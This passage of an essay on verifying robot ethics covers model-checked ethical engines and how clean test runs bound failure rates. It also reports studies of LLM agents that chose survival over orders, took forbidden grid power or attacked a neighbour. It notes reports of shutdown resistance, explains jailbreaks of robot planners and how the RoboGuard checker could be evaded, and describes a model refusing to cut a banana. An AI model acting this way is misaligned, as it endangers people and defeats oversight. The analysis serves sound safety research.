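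They then tested the engine's choices without any world around it. The model checker offered it four actions. Each action could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: the human falls into the hole, the robot falls in, the human collides with something, or the robot does. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four together. Leaving out the notation for beliefs, one property that held in every case was

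$$\Box\,\big[\,selected(a_1) \wedge falls(human, a_1) \;\Rightarrow\; falls(human, a_2) \wedge falls(human, a_3) \wedge falls(human, a_4)\,\big]$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "always". If the engine selects an action that it predicts will end with the human in the hole, it predicts the same outcome for every other action. Another proven property concerns self-preservation. If the selected action drops the robot into the hole, each alternative would either do the same, drop the human in, or cause the human to collide with something.

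Within the model, the published proof is much stronger than a series of successful runs because it covers every case. But the model includes only one set of outcomes for humans per action. The engine adds up the harm to all humans, so with the original scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, bumping into three people would count as 12. The engine would then choose to let one of them fall into the hole instead, and the proof would still be correct.

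Dennis, Fisher and Winfield also tested the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, while each of two humans had a 50% chance of stepping toward the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, and that a human never fell in if the robot knew the human was in danger and had a safe path to reach them.

Even so, the second human fell into the hole with a probability of about 72%. The robot could not detect any danger until the humans started to move. By then it had already gone to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and it couldn't reach the second human because the hole lay between them. The engine still met its guarantee, which covered only humans the robot could reach.

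The authors acknowledge that the engine considers one action at a time, so it cannot foresee that a harmless move now will leave only harmful ones later. They add that the engine can be no better than its simulator, and that somebody else has to decide the priorities. The proof also applied to a different program from the one on the real e-puck, which added up weighted scores.

### From scores to comparisons

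Four years later, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues closed much of that gap in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They wrote a Nao robot's ethical reasoner in a special style of Python, which their software automatically translated into a form the model checker could read.

The robot followed Asimov's laws in a setting much like Vanderelst and Winfield's, with one safe object and one dangerous one. Their robot had combined the laws in a numerical formula, which is awkward for a model checker because a number can take endlessly many values. The new reasoner compares two tasks one law at a time, based only on which task is better under that law or whether they tie.

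This change also helps in testing strong motivations. A task that is ten times as dangerous for the robot as another still counts only as "worse", so checking every possible comparison covers every size of danger. An engineer who trusted the model would not need to increase the robot's self-protective motive step by step, at least for the part of that motive that goes through the reasoner.

The property for Asimov's third law is roughly this. If the robot chooses a task that is more dangerous for itself than another available task, then the other task must either put the human in more danger or leave the robot farther from where a human ordered it to go. (This follows the paper's explanation in words, because its symbols are not consistent about which side of a comparison is the better task.)

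| Tasks to choose from | Assumptions about comparisons | States checked | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | None | Not completed | Stopped after a week |
| 3 | No circles | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

If task 1 were better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1, no task would be best and the robot would choose none of them. When the model checking allowed such circular comparisons, it quickly found cases where the robot did nothing. Bremner and colleagues argue informally that distances between real objects can't produce circular comparisons. They also suggest a monitor that would detect a broken assumption while the robot is running.

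In the rescue experiments, the robot compared five tasks, because the planner added three to the original two. The authors consider the check with three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but this leaves out the original two. The check isn't a proof for five tasks, though it is probably sufficient in practice, since the code compares tasks in pairs and a fault would be likely to appear with three.

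The proof covers only the choice between tasks. It assumes that the robot has already located the human, guessed where she is going and predicted her path. It also doesn't cover the motors, or any reflex or module that can move the robot without going through the reasoner. The authors say they cannot show that such an agent always does the right thing, but they can show that its actions are "taken for the right reasons".

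It also leaves out the thresholds. The reasoner treats two tasks as equally good for the human if both keep her far enough from danger, and someone has to set that distance. Bremner and colleagues point out that a large threshold for danger to the robot could make it more protective of itself.

Their own experiments show how a threshold can affect how close the human gets to danger. In one, the robot treated anything within 1.5 metres of the dangerous object as too close, and it stopped the human well away from it. In another, the researchers lowered that distance to 1 metre and added a rule that favoured a longer wait at the meeting point, and the robot stopped the human much closer to the danger. Both runs obeyed Asimov's laws and count as successes, so only a measure of near misses would show that the margin had shrunk. The paper reports one representative trial of each of its five experiments,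 which is enough to explain the robot's reasoning but not to estimate how often it fails.

### The right rules, correctly followed

A model checker can confirm that a robot follows its rules even if the rules are bad. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore separate checks of whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly from checks of whether the theory gives the right answer in particular situations, which someone has to decide independently.

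The smart home mentioned earlier, which left its lights off in an emergency, failed a check of the second kind. Its reasoner used the principle of double effect, which forbids using a harmful effect as the means to a good one. The lights had a value of −1, and people needed them to leave the house. They therefore counted as a harmful means to people's safety, which had a value of 10, and the reasoner ruled out the evacuation. The designers found the problem when they tried to prove that the home would always evacuate people in a fire, by day or night. At first, they couldn't agree on how to fix it.

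Checking every situation in a model also doesn't help if the model leaves out the conflict that matters. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its rules rank harm to people as the worst outcome, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The model checker tried every combination of four possible landing sites and confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

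The 2024 paper lists two of the four sites as a threat to property, one as a threat to people and one as no threat. It lists none as damaging the aircraft. The program includes a rule about self-preservation, and the checker examined every combination of sites, but no combination made the aircraft choose between its own safety and someone else's. A fifth site, where the aircraft would survive only by landing on a cow, would have tested that choice.

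### How much do clean runs prove?

Perception and movement are hard to model completely, so testers still have to count runs for those parts of a robot. If a robot fails with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, we can set this probability to 5%:

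$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in $3/n$ appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is called a 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were any higher, this many runs without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty. The shortcut works well for about 30 runs or more.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
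|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty runs without a blow cannot by themselves rule out that a guard robot strikes in nearly one run in ten, though they don't show that such a high rate is likely. To claim a rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean runs or some other evidence, such as a proof about part of the software.

The formula also works only if each run could have turned out differently. The hijacking simulation derives R's behaviour by logic from a fixed set of statements, so a thousand repetitions would all give the same result and count as one run. Even when runs do vary, the bound applies only to the kind of situation tested. After thirty runs without a failure with a man sitting on a bench, we would still know little about how the robot would act if a man had fallen on the floor.

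Varying the strength of the motivation uses up runs quickly. If a laboratory divides 30 runs equally among six strengths, it has five at each, and the bound for each strength is 45%. Doing all 30 at the highest strength would be enough if a stronger desire can only make failure more likely. That assumption is a reasonable guess for a penalty, but the laboratory would have to test it for a robot that can look for ways around a rule.

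Physical tests cannot practically establish very small failure rates. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a laboratory would need about three million runs without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one run a minute, day and night. A simulator as fast as the e-puck's could finish in three and a half days, but the bound would then apply only to the simulated robot.

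## Do these results hold for robots run by language models?

In the robots tested so far, an engineer could find the motivation and the constraint in the software and change either one. That is much harder when a *large language model* does the planning, because nobody writes the model's preferences as code. Developers train the model to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions.

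*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies such as Google DeepMind use language models in robots. One model, the orchestrator, decides what to do, and a second, the executor, turns each decision into joint angles and gripper positions. This arrangement differs from Gat's layers mainly inside the planner. It still puts a slow planner above fast control, so what comes last before the motors still matters.

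The guard robot's retaliation level was a number that an engineer could read or set to zero. If a language model tends to retaliate, that tendency is somewhere among the billions of numbers that also produce its grammar and factual knowledge. An engineer can't simply remove the tendency and run the robot again to find out whether it made the robot hit someone.

The ethical rule may be only a sentence in the *prompt*, the text the model receives as input. The operator's orders are also in the prompt. The model computes its next action from the whole prompt, and no part of the model is known to hold the constraint or apply it last.

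Sharrock and colleagues tested the orchestrator alone, on a wheeled robot so simple that it needed no executor. At each step, the language model received information about the robot's surroundings, wrote out its reasoning and picked an action such as driving, docking or sending a message. The best model completed 40% of the trials, while people operating the robot remotely completed 95%. In one task, the robot had to notice that a user had left his marked place and ask where he was. All six models failed this task every time. A guard robot that made this mistake could follow all its rules about a detainee without noticing that he had gone.

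The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers added to its prompt that it had wheels. It then began to avoid stairs, but when it moved closer to some to photograph them as a warning, it misjudged the distance and drove off the edge.

### A reason to stay switched on

Arkin would largely leave self-preservation out of a military robot, but a robot that plans ahead might acquire it anyway. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless designers explicitly counteract them. When he presented the argument at a conference, he said that even chess robots could be harmful, according to the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

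A chess robot that someone switches off plays no more chess. By its own standard, then, any action that leads to being switched off is a bad one, and it has a reason to prevent it. It needs no fear of death, only a goal and some ability to predict. In a simplified form, let $p$ be the chance that a robot finishes its task if it stays on, $v$ the value of finishing, and $c$ the cost of staying on. If it gets nothing when it is off, it gains by staying on whenever

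$$p\,v > c$$

The strength of this motivation therefore depends on the task. A robot delivering one parcel has a reason to protect itself only until the parcel is delivered, while a robot ordered to guard a door forever always has a reason to protect itself.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with his argument, although some adults at his lectures objected heatedly. He accepts that the argument fails for a few "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off.

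The main objection is that a robot's other goals may outweigh its reason to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals as a whole. Suppose the guard robot puts a value of 3 on watching a cell overnight and 5 on saving power by switching off at midnight. Staying on serves the first goal, but the robot does better overall by switching off.

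The phrase "almost any goal" is also unclear. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes it precise by imagining an agent with randomly drawn preferences. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used a similar idea. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that such an agent is somewhat biased toward choices that keep more options open, but concluded that we should not think it more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

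This is a serious objection to a claim about all possible minds. It matters less for robots, because nobody chooses a robot's goals at random. People buy robots to do jobs, and a robot usually has to be running to do its job. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) states a modest version of the claim, that a system may have a reason to stay active if this helps it complete its goal. That seems right, but it leaves open how strong the reason is.

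Revenge could arise in a similar way. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent might add a desire for retribution to its own goals and reveal it so that others would hesitate to harm it. The threat would be credible because the agent would retaliate even if that left it worse off. Only an agent that can change its own goals could do this, and the simulations below did not test the idea.

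AI systems can also acquire a goal of self-preservation in more ordinary ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that well-intentioned people might give an AI system this goal because they want something more human-like to talk to. A language model may also learn self-preservation from its training text, since people who write about being in danger usually want to escape it.

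### Treasure on the far side of the poison

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for such habits in eight language models. Their simulation was based on Sugarscape, a classic model in which simple agents gather food on a grid. A language model controlled each agent on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching a food source added 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The prompt included these rules but no instruction to survive.

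In the experiment most relevant to overrides, an agent received a prompt to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed a poison area in the other, where the prompt included a warning that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent.

The researchers also put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had. The researchers then repeated the test with one extra sentence in the prompt, which described the agent as a player in a simulation game.

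| Model | Did the task, safe path | Did the task, poison | Attacked when starving | Attacked, with the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
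| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 50% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human text gives language models survival instincts, which can override explicit instructions. The fall from 100% to 33.3% in three of the models is large. The safe path was a good control because it shows that those models could do the task.

But the poison test doesn't clearly show a survival instinct. The agents that complied moved about 6.7 squares north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, so they probably died before they reached the treasure. An agent whose only goal was the treasure would also have had a reason to stop at the edge of the poison, because a dead agent collects nothing. Omohundro's argument would explain that behavior without any instinct. In a better test, the agent would die just after it finished the task.

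How strongly a model protected itself also depended on the situation and, for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a single sentence about games. The results therefore don't fit a single survival drive that is stronger in some models than in others. Gemini 2.5 Pro always walked into the poison, yet killed its neighbour in half of the starvation trials. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but shared its scarce energy in 83.3% of the starvation trials.

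The paper doesn't state how many runs each figure comes from. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and standard deviations also fit six runs, so six is a good guess. By the formula for clean runs, six runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

In these experiments, no ethical rule conflicted with survival. Getting the treasure was only an errand, and the prompt listed killing as an available action. Most owners would want an expensive robot to abandon an errand in order to survive.

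### A forbidden source of power

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, added a rule against taking power from a grid. In their simulation, four agents run by the same language model had to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery or take 10 units from the grid. The prompt warned that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, that using it was forbidden because it directly harmed people, and that doing so was "a major ethical violation".

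The researchers also varied how scarce power was. When it was scarce, all four agents could survive only if they shared the battery fairly, at 2.5 units each. In the other two conditions, they started with enough power to reach the end without drawing from the battery.

Behaviour varied widely across 570 runs with 11 models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B almost never used the forbidden grid, even when they were running out of power. Other models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used it often. Scarcity led to substantially more violations in nearly half the models. The worst case was 36 violations in one run, when power was abundant. A run has at most 52 actions if each agent takes one action a turn.

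The need to survive cannot explain violations by agents that already had enough power to survive. Perhaps these models treated any large supply of power as worth having, or gave little weight to a warning inside what looked like a game. If so, reducing a survival drive to stop the violations would not address their cause.

Every model received the same warning, so its wording cannot explain the differences between models. Those differences must come largely from how the developers built and trained each model.

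Mohammadi and Yavari also tried giving the agents simulated guilt, which rose after each use of the grid, and satisfaction, which rose after cooperation. This cut violations by up to 54%, and some agents apologised or gave power away to make amends without being told to. A high level of guilt only added a sentence to the model's next prompt. Unlike the guilt in Arkin's adaptor, it could not disable anything, so the model could still tap the grid.

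*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested an agent that would lose its position if the company it worked for kept losing money. The paper reports that the agent did its tasks properly in normal conditions but misbehaved under this threat. It also links the misbehaviour to a *persona vector*, a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with a particular trait, in this case self-preservation. Engineers might be able to use this pattern to detect and reduce the misbehaviour. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to finding Robert's grudge inside a language model, though the pattern may not capture the whole trait.

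Other researchers have reported that some language models resist being shut down.

Sharrock and colleagues put their real robot under survival pressure by letting its battery run low and leading the model to believe that its charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture. But it described the screen as showing what looked like an email inbox, and the researchers accept that it may not have understood that the document was confidential. If so, the model misread the screen rather than overriding a constraint to protect itself. A tester would have to make the same request with a full battery to find out whether the low battery mattered.

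The models in these simulations date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models available in late 2026. The test designs should stay useful for longer.

### Asimov's laws, in English

In 2009, roboticists said they could not program Asimov's laws because the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* because the difficulty has partly disappeared now that an engineer can paste the laws into a language model's prompt. They call such a set of written rules a *constitution*.

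Most of the constitutions were generated automatically. One AI model was given a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposed something dangerous to add, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another model added it to the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, and a rule to prevent the bad ones. Software merged thousands of these rules into shorter lists.

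Some rules also went through *auto-amending*, in which a model generates a case where a rule gives the wrong answer and rewrites the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

One of the generated constitutions includes a rule that the robot should put the safety and well-being of others ahead of completing its goals. As worded, this is a lexicographic priority, but nothing forces the model to apply it as one. The model might treat the rule as a strict ranking on one occasion and as one consideration among several on another.

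The researchers tested 339 constitutions on the ASIMOV Benchmark, a large set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. One asks about a school custodian who has just mopped a hallway and leaves without putting up warning signs. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgments. In a second, adversarial version, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following its constitution.

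| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 128 generated rules, from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

In normal use, the best constitution improved the score by only about 4 percentage points, though that means a quarter fewer errors. The gain under adversarial prompts is heavily inflated because models with and without a constitution answered different questions. A model with a constitution had to say whether an instruction violated it, while a model without one had to say whether the instruction was *undesirable*, which is exactly the judgment the adversarial prompt reversed. The researchers acknowledge that this puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. Asimov's laws and the longest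 constitution were tested with the same question, so comparing them is fairer, and the gain there is about 16 points.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest that longer constitutions did better because specific rules leave less room for interpretation. A model with reversed values can still tell whether a robot has left a fenced area, but it will misread a rule about doing good. But real attackers would be unlikely to include a reminder to follow the constitution strictly.

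The benchmark measures judgments about instructions, not robot actions. Scheutz and Malle's robot could also identify an impermissible action, but its Action Manager then had to stop the robot from taking it. A constitution in a prompt has no such component to enforce it. A language-model robot could show akrasia by correctly answering that striking a detainee violates its constitution and then planning to strike him.

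In live tests with a camera, a model that used one of these constitutions refused to let someone cut a banana because the banana was fragile. It also objected to cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things, though the researchers note that some people would agree with that objection.

They also tried a constitution as a second check. They took seven harmful commands, such as hitting a pedestrian, that attackers had got from a language model driving a simulated car, and asked a separate model whether each was acceptable. With no constitution or special instructions, the separate model caught five of the seven. Several constitutions raised this to seven, but so did instructions to reason step by step and to remember that the situation was real, without a constitution. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a second model check the command.

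Sermanet and colleagues propose building this into robots as a physically separate "safety brain" that approves every instruction before it reaches the body. The idea is similar to the ethical substrate, but they had not built the safety brain.

### A checker that the user cannot talk to

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built a separate checker called RoboGuard. It sits between the language model that makes the plan and the robot that carries it out.

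An engineer first gives RoboGuard some general rules in English. In the tests there were three: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot moves, its mapping software keeps a list of the places and objects it has found. A second language model reads the rules and this list and works out what the rules require here and now. If there is a person in region 2 and the robot's orders are to run into people, for example, the requirement might be

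$$\Box\,\neg\,goto(region_2)$$

which means that the robot must never go to region 2. RoboGuard joins the requirements from all its rules with "and". An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then goes through the plan step by step. If the plan meets every requirement, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the program replaces it with one that does.

The second language model never receives the user's messages, so those messages cannot *jailbreak* it, that is, get it to do things its training would normally make it refuse. One jailbreaking attack, RoboPAIR, automatically and repeatedly rewrites a harmful request until the robot's model complies.

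Ravichandran and colleagues wrote 70 requests for harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto a bystander. They tested each request in three kinds of simulated surroundings, for a total of 210 trials per type of attack.

| Type of request | Unsafe plans carried out, no RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a deceptive template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
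| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR with access to RoboGuard's internal state | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| RoboPAIR on a real wheeled robot, 35 requests | 100% | 0% |

RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but there were only ten. This matters because a guard could block every unsafe plan by rejecting all plans.

This is unusually good evidence about architecture. The planner and the checker used the same language model, GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the model's role in the system and what it could read. GPT-4o produced an unsafe plan nine times out of ten as the planner, where attackers could send it messages, but helped stop nearly all of those plans as the checker, where they couldn't.

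The rates are still too high to protect against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 2.3% chance of success, thirty attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one unsafe action. The real robot had no failures in testing, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always meets the requirements, whatever the planner proposes. But the proof takes the requirements as given, and the failures in the simulation arose when a language model wrote them. In some trials, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Arkin's governor had the same weakness.

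RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one test on a real robot, the user ordered the robot to find a person and collide with them. There was nobody on the map at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore, and it blocked the collision only after the robot had found someone. A robot with a reason to hit people would therefore have a better chance of getting past RoboGuard if it never pointed its camera at them, because they would be missing from the map.

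### Prompt, training and checker compared

Engineers can put a constraint in the prompt, train it into the model or enforce it with an external checker. These methods differ in reliability, in all three senses of the word.

The external checker is the most reliable constraint as the motivation grows stronger. RoboGuard examines the plan and not the reason for it, so it rejects a plan to enter region 2 whether the planner wants revenge, a charged battery or a persuasive user's approval. However, the tests used only persuasive users and never gave the robot a motive of its own, and a strong motive could still favour a harmful plan made of permitted steps. A rule in the prompt is not kept separate from the motive, because the model considers the rule together with the reasons for breaking it. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, greater scarcity produced more violations in nearly half the models.

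A *trained disposition* is a tendency that training has built into the model itself, such as refusing requests to hurt people. It can be strong. Without RoboGuard, the planner rejected almost 99% of the plain harmful requests. But it complied 82% of the time when the deceptive template was used, even though the template did not make harm any more rewarding. The disposition seems to have failed because the requests looked different, so its main weakness was that it covered too narrow a range of situations.

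Language models have an advantage over the older systems in unfamiliar situations. A language model has a fair chance of predicting that "go straight" would knock over Briggs's soda cans, without anyone listing every fragile object in advance. Both a prompt and RoboGuard benefit from this. But the same flexibility can lead a model to classify a banana as too fragile to cut. None of the three options helps when the robot has not detected a person.

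Changes to the software affect each option differently. Anyone who can edit the prompt can delete the rule, and an edit that doesn't mention the rule may also weaken it, as the sentence about games suggests. Changing one sentence in the prompt might be enough to turn the robot against people, which Vanderelst and Winfield had to do by changing a line of code.

A trained disposition survives changes to the prompt better, but it may not survive the next version of the model. Developers don't copy dispositions directly from one model to the next, and a more capable model is not necessarily more obedient.

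Engineers can replace the planner without changing RoboGuard, which makes the checker the most durable of the three. Its reliability still depends on its own language model. When Ravichandran and colleagues stopped that model from reasoning step by step, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and when they also made its answers more random, it rose to 25.7%. Someone trying to make the robot respond faster could easily change both settings, weakening the protection without altering any of the three safety rules.
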